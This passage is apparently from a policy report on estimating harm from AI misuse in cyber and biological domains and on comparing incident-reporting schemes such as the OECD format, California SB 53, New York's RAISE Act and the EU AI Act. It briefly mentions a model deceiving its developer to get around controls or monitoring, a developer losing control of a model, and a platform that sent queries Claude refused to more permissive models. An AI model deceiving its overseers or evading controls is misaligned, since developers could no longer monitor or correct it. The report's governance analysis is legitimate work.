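| Actors | Confirmed actors who used the AI model, if someone can estimate the share detected | How many would have been active without AI |
| Attempts per actor | Targets per month in reconstructed cases | The same actor's pace without AI |
| Chance of success | Successes and failures, where investigators could trace both | The chance without AI, or with an unreleased AI model |
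| Harm per success | Ransom demands and amounts of stolen data | Victims' full losses, and harm from attacks that have never happened |

### Nine hacking scenarios

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. It estimates harm without AI from police data, security companies' reports and past cases, mostly from before criminals widely used AI.

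To estimate harm with AI, the risk models use benchmark scores as "key risk indicators", which stand in for a risk that can't be measured directly. The benchmarks are Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. Nine security experts estimated how each factor in ransomware attacks on small businesses would change if an AI model could solve tasks of a given difficulty. They gave a best guess and a plausible range, discussed their reasons, and then estimated again. A simulation drew values from these ranges many times to produce a range for the total harm.

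The researchers invited 43 experts, but covering all nine scenarios would have required thousands of estimates. They therefore also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds and used its estimates across the scenarios.

These estimates implied that the best AI models of late 2025 increased expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios and reduced it in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools could mislead attackers or slow them down. But they gave narrower ranges than the researchers had used for the world without AI. This excluded some of the rare, very large losses and lowered the average, so part of the reduction may be unrelated to AI.

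The human experts disagreed much more about the number of actors, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success, partly because a probability can't exceed 100% while a number of actors has no fixed limit. Still, enforcement data could help most in estimating the numbers of actors and attempts, where the experts needed help.

Some answers also suggest that the task was hard to follow. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the value given for a world without AI, and another gave the same estimate however capable the AI model was. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

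### A common minimum for three companies

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to connect expected harm with existing thresholds. It proposes that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI share a minimum threshold for each type of risk and a way of measuring it that outsiders could audit. Each company could still set a stricter threshold.

For hacking, they start with an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That figure draws on surveys of British businesses and American individuals, and on security spending. They treat the $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound.

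They then divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack. They describe the model as calibrated with public incident data, but real incidents affect it mainly through this total. They chose the number of attempts, success rate and loss for each type so that the ten products would add up to $500 billion. None of these figures therefore came from an Anthropic or Google case file, although such a file could contradict one of them.

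Their main indicator of AI capability is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Claude Opus 4.6 never completed it in ten attempts, GPT-5.5 completed it twice and Mythos Preview completed it six times. The authors use Mythos Preview's 60% as the success rate for additional AI-assisted attacks on large companies. Three of the ten types show how the calculation works:

| Type of attack | Harm without AI | Additional attempts with AI | Success rate of additional attempts | Added harm |
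|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for passwords | 80 million × 10% × $10,000 = $80 billion | 20% | 12% | $19.2 billion |
| Ransomware against large companies | 50,000 × 50% × $4 million = $100 billion | 10% | 60% | $12 billion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 60 × 10% × $3 billion = $18 billion | 2% | 0.2% | $7 million |

Over all ten types, the added harm comes to $67.9 billion a year if Mythos Preview were open to any customer.

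The calculation counts harm from additional attempts but, unlike the general equation, omits harm from any improvement in the attempts that criminals would have made anyway. If AI also raised the success rate of the original 80 million phishing attempts from 10% to 12%, phishing alone would add $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion.

### How far the $67.9 billion moves

| Assumption | Added harm per year |
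|---|---|
| Central estimate | $67.9 billion |
| Cybercrime without AI costs $100 billion | $13.6 billion |
| Cybercrime without AI costs $1 trillion | $135.8 billion |
| AI-assisted defence cancels half of the added harm from common, low-skill attacks | $43.1 billion |
| AI-assisted defence cancels three quarters of it | $30.7 billion |
| GPT-5.5's score replaces Mythos Preview's | $55.9 billion |
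| The AI model never completes the simulated attack | $49.9 billion |

The last two rows show a problem with using the total as a capability threshold. An AI model that always fails the simulated attack would still add almost three quarters as much harm as one that succeeds 60% of the time. This is because most of the total comes from phishing, email fraud and other common crimes, and the simulated attack does not measure how much AI helps with those. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that the large share for common crimes results from how they chose to divide the $500 billion.

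The simulated attack gives a 60% chance that an attack on a large company succeeds, while multiplying the step-by-step estimates borrowed from SaferAI's ransomware scenario gives 8.4%. This conflict is unresolved, and using 8.4% would lower the total to about $52 billion.

The paper's most confident conclusion is that opening Mythos Preview to any customer would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. The $1 billion threshold comes from California's Senate Bill 53, which applies it to damage from a single incident, whereas the paper's total adds up millions of small crimes. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is rough. The threshold is also very easy to exceed, since an AI model would only have to increase the cost of cybercrime by 0.2%.

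Their proposed minimum threshold doesn't depend on the dollar estimates. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model could complete the simulated attack at all within a fixed computing budget. In April 2026, this rule would have applied to both GPT-5.5, which OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity, and Mythos Preview, for which Anthropic had no cyber threshold.

The paper proposes requiring the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, to avoid relying on one lucky run. But with the type of interval it uses, one success always puts the lower end above zero, so a single completion would still be enough. The chance of reaching the threshold therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. An AI model with a true success rate of 5% would have a 40% chance of reaching it in ten attempts, and a 99% chance in 100.

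The paper doesn't estimate harm from automated AI research. A company would reach the threshold for automated AI research if AI progress ran at five times its usual rate for at least three months. Misuse records can't provide evidence of such a speedup.

### Adding safeguards to the estimate

The harm also depends on who can use the AI model. Anterola and colleagues estimate that Mythos Preview would add $135.8 billion in harm a year if anyone could download it, $39.3 billion if it were open to all customers behind safety filters, and $0.32 billion if only vetted customers could use it.

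The figure for vetted access depends mostly on a guess about how well vetting works. The paper assumes that vetting would let through 0.1% of the harm from the least skilled attackers and 9% of the harm from the most capable states. It cites no source for either number and describes both as targets for auditors to check. Safeguards would have to remove about 98.5% of the harm to bring the total below $1 billion.

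*Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and collaborators, describes a method for replacing such guesses with test results. Testers try to get past a developer's safeguards and record how much effort it takes. A risk model combines these measurements with capability tests and a threat model to estimate how much real misuse the safeguards would prevent. After release, the developer keeps collecting evidence, for example through a bounty for jailbreaks, and improves the safeguards if the estimated risk becomes too high.

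Enforcement records would be a useful addition, because a paid tester may keep trying for a shorter or longer time than a criminal would. Developers could check estimates of effort against how long banned users kept trying and how many came back with new accounts.

### The probability of having crossed a threshold

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, propose estimating the probability that an AI model has crossed a threshold. They object that companies treat thresholds as yes-or-no cut-offs and define them with vague words such as "meaningful". With a probability, a company could see that it was getting closer to a threshold.

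They would calculate the probability with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables. Each variable has several possible states, and their probabilities depend on the variables that feed into it. In their phishing example, the variables include how believable the messages are, who the attackers are, how much phishing the defences detect and how quickly defenders adapt. When new evidence changes one variable, the network updates the others. SaferAI's cyber models are also Bayesian networks, but they calculate annual losses.

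The phishing example shows why a network needs trials as well as incident counts. In one cited experiment, automated, personalised messages got 54% of recipients to click, about the same as messages from human experts, while ordinary phishing messages got 12%. The experiment provides a success rate with AI and two comparisons without it. The reported number of observed phishing attacks roughly quadrupled between the second quarters of 2020 and 2025, but that count doesn't show how many of the additional attacks involved AI or how many would have happened anyway.

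Jackson and colleagues open with the 2025 extortion campaign against 17 organisations as evidence that AI has lowered the skill needed for a sophisticated attack. They also propose testing a network on this case by giving it the data available beforehand and checking whether it predicts the campaign. A network that always predicted an attack would pass, so the test should also include periods in which nothing comparable happened.

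The case also shows how an error in a case summary could change the result. The paper describes the criminal as having limited technical skills, while Anthropic called the same person sophisticated. If an analyst entered "low skill", the network would treat the campaign as strong evidence that AI helps beginners carry out serious attacks, but entering "high skill" would make it very weak evidence.

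### Updating an estimate with 60 cases

Jackson and colleagues suggest combining experts' estimates with new cases by treating each estimate as if it came from a certain number of observations. The more confident the experts are, the more observations their estimate counts as, and the more new cases it takes to change it.

The following example uses invented numbers for ransomware attacks on small businesses. It assumes that every attacker who uses AI uses the same developer's model.

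| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 6% |
| Harm per success | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $10 million | $21.6 million |

The experts therefore expect AI to add $11.6 million of harm a year.

Over the next year, the developer's investigators confirm 60 actors, who made 900 attempts and succeeded 54 times. That is 15 attempts per actor and a success rate of 6%, exactly as the experts expected, so only the number of actors needs updating. Suppose the experts' estimate of 120 actors is worth as much as a year in which investigators detected 10% of actors and found 12. If actors are detected independently of one another, a standard formula gives:

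*new estimate of actors = (12 + confirmed actors) ÷ (0.1 + share detected)*

| Assumed share detected | Actors | Expected harm with AI | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new cases | 120 | $21.6 million | $11.6 million |
| 50% | 120 | $21.6 million | $11.6 million |
| 10% | 360 | $64.8 million | $54.8 million |

Depending on the detection rate assumed, the same 60 cases either leave the estimate unchanged or make it almost five times as high. If the developer had set a limit of $50 million of added harm, the estimate would be well within the limit at one detection rate and over it at the other. Measuring the detection rate, for example with planted test conversations, could therefore be more useful than finding another 20 cases.

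The larger estimate comes from the model having more criminal users than the experts had thought. The success rate stayed at 6%, so the estimate is not evidence of a more capable model. Expected harm can cross a limit just because more people use the model, which is one reason to use the estimate to help set capability thresholds, as Anterola and colleagues do, rather than to replace them.

The new cases also cast doubt on the estimate of harm without AI. If there are three times as many ransomware actors as the experts thought, the experts may have underestimated how many there were before AI. With 300 actors instead of 100, harm without AI would be $30 million, and AI would add $34.8 million instead of $54.8 million. The developer couldn't tell from its own records which figure was closer to the truth.

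### Biased samples of incidents

One objection to using incident data is that known incidents are not typical. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that attackers mostly reveal their successes, and that victims can report only the attacks they notice and may keep those quiet to protect their reputations.

Suppose the investigators in the invented example recorded every success but only half of the failures. The 54 successes would then have come from 1,746 attempts, for a success rate of 3.1% instead of 6%. The estimate of added harm wouldn't change, because the number of successes is the same. But a preparedness team would think each attempt was about twice as likely to succeed as it really was, and could overestimate the AI model's ability.

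Undetected actors may also succeed more or less often than detected ones. If they were half as likely to succeed, the added harm at a 10% detection rate would fall from $54.8 million to $27.8 million. It would rise if they had avoided detection because they were more skilled.

The modellers respond by giving wide ranges, having outside experts review the figures and combining many kinds of sources. Combining sources helps when their biases differ. Security companies, for instance, may exaggerate a threat to sell products, while victims may play it down. But police, security companies and AI developers all lack data on undetected attacks, so combining their data can't correct for that gap.

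### Experts' guesses about the key terms

Critics can also object that the most important numbers are guesses. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates of the increase in harm were in places more than ten times as high as the simulated experts' estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 specialists, reports no consensus on which methods are state of the art. It also lists getting well-calibrated estimates from experts as an unsolved problem.

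Murray and colleagues reply in their methods paper that numbers make disagreements and mistakes easier to find. If a risk model predicted a tenfold increase in damage and annual losses didn't change, its makers would know they had to review it. A prediction that AI will "significantly" increase risk is much harder to prove wrong.

This argument is good for large effects but weaker for smaller ones. The $67.9 billion estimate is about 14% of the assumed cost of cybercrime without AI, which could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Annual totals this uncertain couldn't confirm or rule out a 14% increase. Narrower predictions, such as how many small businesses one ransomware group attacks per month, would be easier to check.

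### Biological weapons

Rare catastrophes are the hardest case because there are almost no incidents to use as input. Anterola and colleagues tried to apply their method to biological weapons and concluded that they couldn't yet set a threshold. Data on hacking can correct a bad estimate of attempts, success or harm, but nobody has observed any of these for a sophisticated biological attack.

Murray and colleagues point out that the absence of recent attacks sets an upper limit on the risk, but the limit is loose. If no attack had happened in 20 years and the risk had been constant, the true rate could be as high as one attack every seven years, at 95% confidence. Capable AI models have existed for a much shorter time, so the absence of attacks is even weaker evidence of how much risk they add.

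The method can still show where AI would matter most. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into planning, acquiring the agent, enhancing it, formulating it, delivering it and evading controls. AI models already do well on tests of planning, but the main obstacles in acquisition, formulation and delivery are physical materials and hands-on skill. If those stages remain very difficult, even excellent help with planning will barely increase the chance of a successful attack.

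However, the paper warns against treating acquisition and delivery as single obstacles, because an attacker may have several ways around each. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, there is a 19% chance that at least one will work. The paper also predicts that automated laboratories and specialised biological design tools will make the physical stages easier over time.

Once better data exist, a developer could use a proposed threshold based on experts' estimates. An AI model might reach it if, for example, those estimates implied that the model at least doubled the chance of a successful attack in the highest 10% of simulated outcomes. The increase would have to come from the acquisition, formulation and delivery stages. Nobody has yet published estimates for each stage that several companies accept, though a research consortium led by FAR.AI is working on the problem.

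Even without a completed attack, enforcement records of where suspicious projects stalled could help those experts check their assumptions about which stages are hardest.

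## Proposed and legal scales for grading severity

Records of stalled projects can help risk modellers only if investigators at different companies write down the same things. Researchers, international bodies and legislatures have produced several shared schemes for describing misuse and AI incidents. These were designed for other purposes, such as determining whether people use a model for a given harm or whether a developer must notify a government. None of the schemes below grades misuse by uplift, which most capability thresholds depend on.

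### Plausibility, performance and observed use

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) puts laboratory tests and real-world misuse in a single sequence to estimate how likely people are to use a given AI system for a particular malicious purpose.

| Stage | Question | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Could the system do this at all? | Red-teaming by people or by other AI models |
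| Performance | How well can it do this? | Benchmarks, experiments, comparisons with other tools |
| Observed use | Do people use it for this? | Account monitoring, investigations, incident databases |

A single success is enough to establish plausibility, and a near miss may be enough too, because better tools or further training could turn it into a success. The performance stage covers quality, reliability, cost and improvement over other methods, so uplift belongs there. In a 2023 exercise, for example, students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. This made misuse plausible, but the study didn't test whether a search engine would have done as well. Later studies that made such comparisons had more mixed results.

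Goldstein and Sastry recommend recording the application, actor and frequency of observed use. A developer might expect terrorists to ask a model for new chemical weapons, then find that they use it to plan the timing of an attack. Or the people asking about chemistry might turn out to work for a state with little expertise of its own. Either discovery would be a reason to rewrite the threat model. Frequency matters because one request from one terrorist is a much smaller problem than dozens of groups asking follow-up questions.

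These three factors don't include how much the model helped. An investigator could complete the observed-use stage without recording it, and a preparedness team would then have to rely on the performance stage for evidence of uplift. To connect the stages, Goldstein and Sastry suggest using data on real misuse as a stand-in for outcomes that researchers can't ethically produce in an experiment. They also accept that the work is less orderly than three stages imply, because an observed case can reveal a danger that nobody had thought to test.

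They warn that observed cases may differ systematically from undetected ones, and that collecting more cases may not correct this. Suppose 20 novices and 20 experts use a model for weapons research, and investigators find 80% of the novices and 10% of the experts. They would record 16 novices and two experts, so novices would seem to make up 89% of these users instead of half. Another year at the same rates would double both counts, and the novice share would still appear to be 89%.

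Observed use of one model is also a poor guide to how people will use the next. People who ignored an earlier model may adopt a better one, and the new model may be useful for tasks the old one failed at.

### The OECD's 29 criteria

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, wants countries to report AI incidents in the same format. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria for these reports. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's relation to the incident, details of the person reporting it, supporting material, severity, and type of harm.

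An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, for example to health, critical infrastructure, human rights or property. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The severity field has five grades: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster.

These grades depend heavily on whether harm has already happened. If a novice used a model to complete a critical step towards a biological weapon and the police intervened in time, the case would be a serious hazard at most. If a delivery robot broke a pedestrian's wrist, the case would be an incident. The robot case may matter more to a product-safety regulator, but a preparedness team would learn far more from the novice's case.

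Perset and colleagues collected 88 candidate criteria from four sources: an OECD system for classifying AI, a database of AI incidents, a portal for product recalls, and a monitor that finds incidents in the news. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 that filled gaps. None of the criteria covers what a user could do beforehand, partly because product recalls and news stories rarely describe it.

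The name and version of the AI system are optional, so two reports could have identical mandatory entries even if one concerned Haiku 4.5 and the other the much newer Opus 5. Organisations that adopt the format can easily fix this, because Perset and colleagues allow them to make more of the criteria mandatory.

The field also has a single option, "overreliance and intentional misuse", for both a doctor who accepts an AI tool's bad advice and a person who uses facial recognition to watch people without their consent. Anyone searching the field for misuse would have to read each description to exclude cases of overreliance.

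The optional field for autonomy is more useful. Its levels range from an AI system that only supports people to one that acts with no human in the loop. An analyst could use it to record what set GTG-1002 apart from other hacking campaigns, a difference that the codes in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue did not cover.

### Taxonomies in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database, one of the OECD's four sources, records harms and near harms from AI systems. Reviewers vet each entry, and annotators then add detail using two taxonomies. According to Perset and colleagues, the CSETv1 taxonomy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has 70 criteria, covering the type of harm, the AI system, the sector, the people and organisations involved, and the place and date. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy has 18, which cover what a system was for, which technology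 it used and why it failed.

The database includes near harms, which gives it an advantage over a scheme limited to completed damage. However, both taxonomies suit accidents better than misuse. When a model does exactly what a malicious user wants, the technology has worked, so an annotator looking for a cause of failure would have to treat the missing refusal as the fault. That might be reasonable, but the annotation would then describe the model's safeguards rather than its capability.

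### Critical safety incidents in California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 has a cut-off instead of a scale. It requires developers of "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report every critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of such incidents.

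| Critical safety incident | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters | Yes, death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Yes |
| The developer loses control of a model | Yes, death or injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | No, but it must show materially increased catastrophic risk |

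Most serious misuse would have to qualify under the second kind. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or certain other crimes "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; or evading the control of its developer or user.

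Almost all the misuse cases that developers have published fall short of this definition. The hacking group GTG-50020 demanded at most $2.5 million from a single victim, which is 1/400 of the $1 billion threshold. GTG-1002 might not have qualified even if it had caused billions in damage, because people still made the important decisions, and a court could call that meaningful oversight. The No Bell propaganda operation involved none of the three kinds of conduct. Anthropic ran its contractor platforms without biological classifiers for 11 months, but that failure also would not have qualified because it led to no known harm.

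Under the fourth kind of incident, the law may require a report before anyone is hurt if a model deceives its developer. It does not require one at that stage when a person obtains dangerous help from a model. An earlier version of the bill was broader, but amendments limited some categories to incidents that actually result in harm, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. As a result, an emergency office does not have to read thousands of reports about blocked requests, but it also misses reports of the near misses that would be most useful for judging a threshold.

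One exclusion in the law resembles a test of uplift. A risk doesn't count as catastrophic if it comes from information that is publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). The exclusion covers a recipe in a textbook but not one available only from a rival's chatbot. This is close to Google's baseline of a world without generative AI. But the exclusion depends on whether the information is public, and a novice may be unable to find or understand public information without the model.

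The report can be very short. A developer must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These four items would alert the state to an emergency, but they would tell a preparedness team little about the user's skill or the help the model gave.

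New York has copied California's definition. The current text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the same four items but allows only 72 hours. That period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the legal summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

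### Serious incidents in European law

The European Union's definition requires much less harm than California's definition of a catastrophic risk. Under the AI Act, as summarised in Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

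- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reports that the draft European guidance counts an illness that requires hospital treatment as serious harm to health, so one person in hospital could be enough to require a report. California also requires reports of some incidents that injure a single person, but only if they involve access to a model's parameters or loss of control. It would require a report of harm from someone using a model to build a weapon only if the harm reached the much higher level of a catastrophic risk.

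It is less clear whether successful misuse counts as an "incident or malfunction". The European Commission's draft guidelines, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), give misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour as examples. A model that gives a poisoner a correct answer has none of these faults, unless its failure to refuse counts as unexpected behaviour.

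The draft also contains a test of causation, under which an incident caused the harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. Like uplift, this compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, but the two can give different answers. If a criminal could have obtained equally good malware from a rival's model, the first model gave no uplift over that alternative. But without the first model, the attack might have happened on another day or to another victim, so the harm in its concrete form could still depend on that model.

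The Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in sensitive sectors, to report these incidents. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have separate duties, which they can meet by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, they also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

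| | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer reports | Critical safety incidents | The same | Serious incidents |
| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Contents | Date, why it qualifies, short description, whether use was internal | The same | Timeline, harm, people affected, chain of events, the model's involvement, corrective action, root cause |
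| Follow-up | Optional amended report | Optional amended report | Updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution |

The European report is much better evidence because its account of the chain of events and the model's involvement could show which step the model helped with. The code's text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also commits developers to using serious incidents and monitoring after release when they assess a model's risks. The results can lead to a broader assessment or a completely new one. Misuse with no victim could therefore affect the assessment through monitoring, even if the developer never had to report it.

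Signatories to the code also agree to document relevant information in advance, because it is often scattered and may be overwritten before a company learns of an incident. This matters for misuse too, since nobody can establish later which classifiers were active during a conversation if the developer didn't record that setting.

### The bird-flu case in each scheme

In Anthropic's avian influenza investigation, a scientist got mostly clerical help from Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. The case is a useful test because Anthropic published more about the models' contribution than it did for the other biological cases.

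The entries below are one reasonable way to code the published facts. Anthropic's ARiES score and the Breakout Scale are missing because they cover hacking and influence operations.

| Scheme | How an analyst might code the case | Facts with no dedicated field |
|---|---|---|
| PPOu | Observed use: research planning, by a scientist, in one case over several weeks. Malicious purpose not established | Safeguards in force, step in the threat model, how Anthropic found the case |
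| OECD | Hazard, if the research could plausibly lead to physical harm. Model versions optional | Prior skill, step, likely alternative, safeguards in force |
| CSETv1 | Possible near harm involving an AI model in biological research | Likely alternative, uplift |
| Goals, Methods and Failures | Research assistance from a language model. No clear failure | Prior skill, step, likely alternative |
| California and New York | Not reportable, because nobody was harmed | Everything, because there is no report |
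| EU serious incident | Not reportable, for the same reason | Everything, unless the developer's own monitoring preserves it |

The PPOu entry requires a judgment about intent that the evidence can't support. Goldstein and Sastry ask whether people use a system for a malicious purpose, but Anthropic didn't claim that the scientist had one. An analyst who answered "yes" would accuse someone who may be working on a vaccine, but answering "no" would remove the case from the record. For a capability threshold, it is more useful to ask what help the scientist received, whatever the purpose.

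The OECD's "hazard" has a similar weakness. Research on bird flu in mammals could plausibly contribute to a pandemic, but so could much ordinary virology. Analysts would learn little from the label if they applied it to all of this research, and if they applied it only to work at foreign military institutes, it would mostly measure suspicion of the institution.

In the two US states, the developer would not have to report this case, even if Haiku 4.5 had solved a problem that had stopped the research for a year, as long as nobody was hurt. If Haiku 4.5 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, the duty to report wouldn't apply to it even after a disaster, although California encourages developers to report such cases voluntarily.

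### An illustrative shared record

The missing facts could fit into a short record like the illustrative one below, which no developer or regulator has adopted. It separates what the model did, which is usually in the logs, from what the actor could have done without it, which is a judgement.

| Field | Possible entries | Bird-flu case |
|---|---|---|
| Model and safeguards in force | Version, active classifiers, type of access | Sonnet 4, then Haiku 4.5, with basic safeguards |
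| Actor's prior skill | No training, basic training, working specialist, leading specialist, unknown | Working specialist |
| Threat-model step | Ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation, release, none of these | Ideation |
| Help given | Refused, clerical, technical advice, completed technical step | Mostly clerical, with some technical advice |
| Likely alternative | Equally good, slower or costlier, tried and failed, unknown | Unknown |
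| Outcome | Abandoned, failed, step completed, harm, unknown | Unknown, with no reported harm |
| Detection route | Classifier, search by institution, outside tip, victim's report, other | Not published |
| Confidence | Low, medium or high for each field above | High for the models, low for the likely alternative |

The steps come from OpenAI's biological threat model, and a hacking record would need different ones. Developers would also have to agree on the steps and write them down before investigators could assign cases to them. This may be difficult. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems.

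The fields are more useful when searched in combination than when added into a total. A preparedness team assessing a threshold for novices could search for people with basic training who had tried a step and failed, then completed it with the model's help. For a threshold concerning well-resourced teams, it could search for working specialists who had received help that normally requires a leading specialist. Neither search would return the bird-flu case. That result would be fair on the published facts, but the team could see from the unknown alternative where the record might be wrong.

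An "unknown" entry is better than a blank, because a blank could mean either that the investigator looked and found nothing or that they never looked. If investigators entered "unknown" for the alternative in 70 of 100 records, the company would know that its case files couldn't yet support a claim about uplift.

A team needs to know how each case was detected to correct for selection effects, such as those of a classifier that screens only for known weapons.

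### Sharing records between developers

Sharing between companies could fill the field that is hardest for one company to complete alone. When Claude refused questions, the chikungunya platform sent them to more permissive models. If another developer had logs of the answers, the two companies could learn whether the alternative model was equally good. They could also avoid counting the same project twice if both used the same case number.

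Companies already exchange some leads, as when Meta alerted OpenAI to No Bell. A permanent arrangement would need someone to hold the records. Goldstein and Sastry mention the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as a possible host for shared red-teaming standards, including rules for handling dangerous information. Such a body could also store misuse records, though it might be reluctant to publish findings that embarrassed its members. A government institute would be more independent, but companies might tell it less.

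Healthcare and aviation databases often include near misses and harmless events as well as accidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies of safety-critical industries. It treats how far a reported risk has materialised as a basic design choice, along with who reports, whether reporting is compulsory and whether reporters are anonymous. A shared misuse record would work best if it focused on events that stop short of harm, since most of the informative biological cases have no victims.

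*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Goldstein and Sastry recommend letting companies report anonymously to a trusted third party if reporting is voluntary. However, a record that names Sonnet 4 also identifies Anthropic. The third party would have to keep the model's name private and publish something vaguer, such as the model's score on a common biology test. Other developers could then judge whether their own models were likely to give similar help.

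### The costs of a common record

The most obvious drawback is the analyst time required. If a full record took three hours, the 832 hacking accounts that Anthropic studied would require about 2,500 hours, or a year and a half of one person's work. Full records for 11.4 million banned accounts would be impractical. A developer could complete the record only for cases that reached a human investigator and involved a threat model for severe harm, plus a small random sample of the rest to check what the selection missed.

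Privacy is harder to protect because a record might identify a scientist even without a name. Few people in any country study how bird flu adapts to mammals, so a speciality, institution and dates might be enough. Broad categories such as "working specialist" reduce this risk. The developer could keep the detailed evidence and let outside reviewers inspect a sample on site. California and New York exempt the reports they require from public-records requests, but that exemption wouldn't automatically cover files that companies share with each other.

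A shared record could also help attackers. The OECD format has an optional field for steps to reproduce an incident, which makes sense for a faulty product but would be dangerous for a jailbreak or a weapons protocol. Recording how each case was detected is also risky, because a list of cases that classifiers missed would show attackers which subjects to ask about. Developers would need a restricted version for vetted specialists and a public version without methods. In the public version, they might disclose that a model completed a technical step but not which step.

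Tidy categories can also make guesses look like measurements. If two analysts agree on each of the first seven fields 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they would agree on all seven only 48% of the time. Turning the entries into points and adding them up would hide these disagreements and, as with ARiES, allow very different cases to get the same total. It would be better to keep the fields separate and publish how often analysts agreed on each one.

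Grades may also change once they have consequences. If "completed technical step" led to new tests and a delayed release, an analyst under pressure might choose "technical advice" instead. New York's law guards against one version of this problem by starting the reporting period when there is a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company can't postpone the deadline by postponing its decision. But the penalty for failing to report is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The fine applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so even the larger amount would be less than 0.6% of revenue.

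Developers could reduce the pressure by having people outside the release decision assign the grades, and by asking outside specialists to regrade a random sample without seeing the original grades. They could also watch for sudden changes in how often analysts use the top category. For example, analysts might put 12 of every 100 cases there before that category triggered new tests, and only two afterwards. If the users and models were similar in both periods, the grading standard had probably changed.
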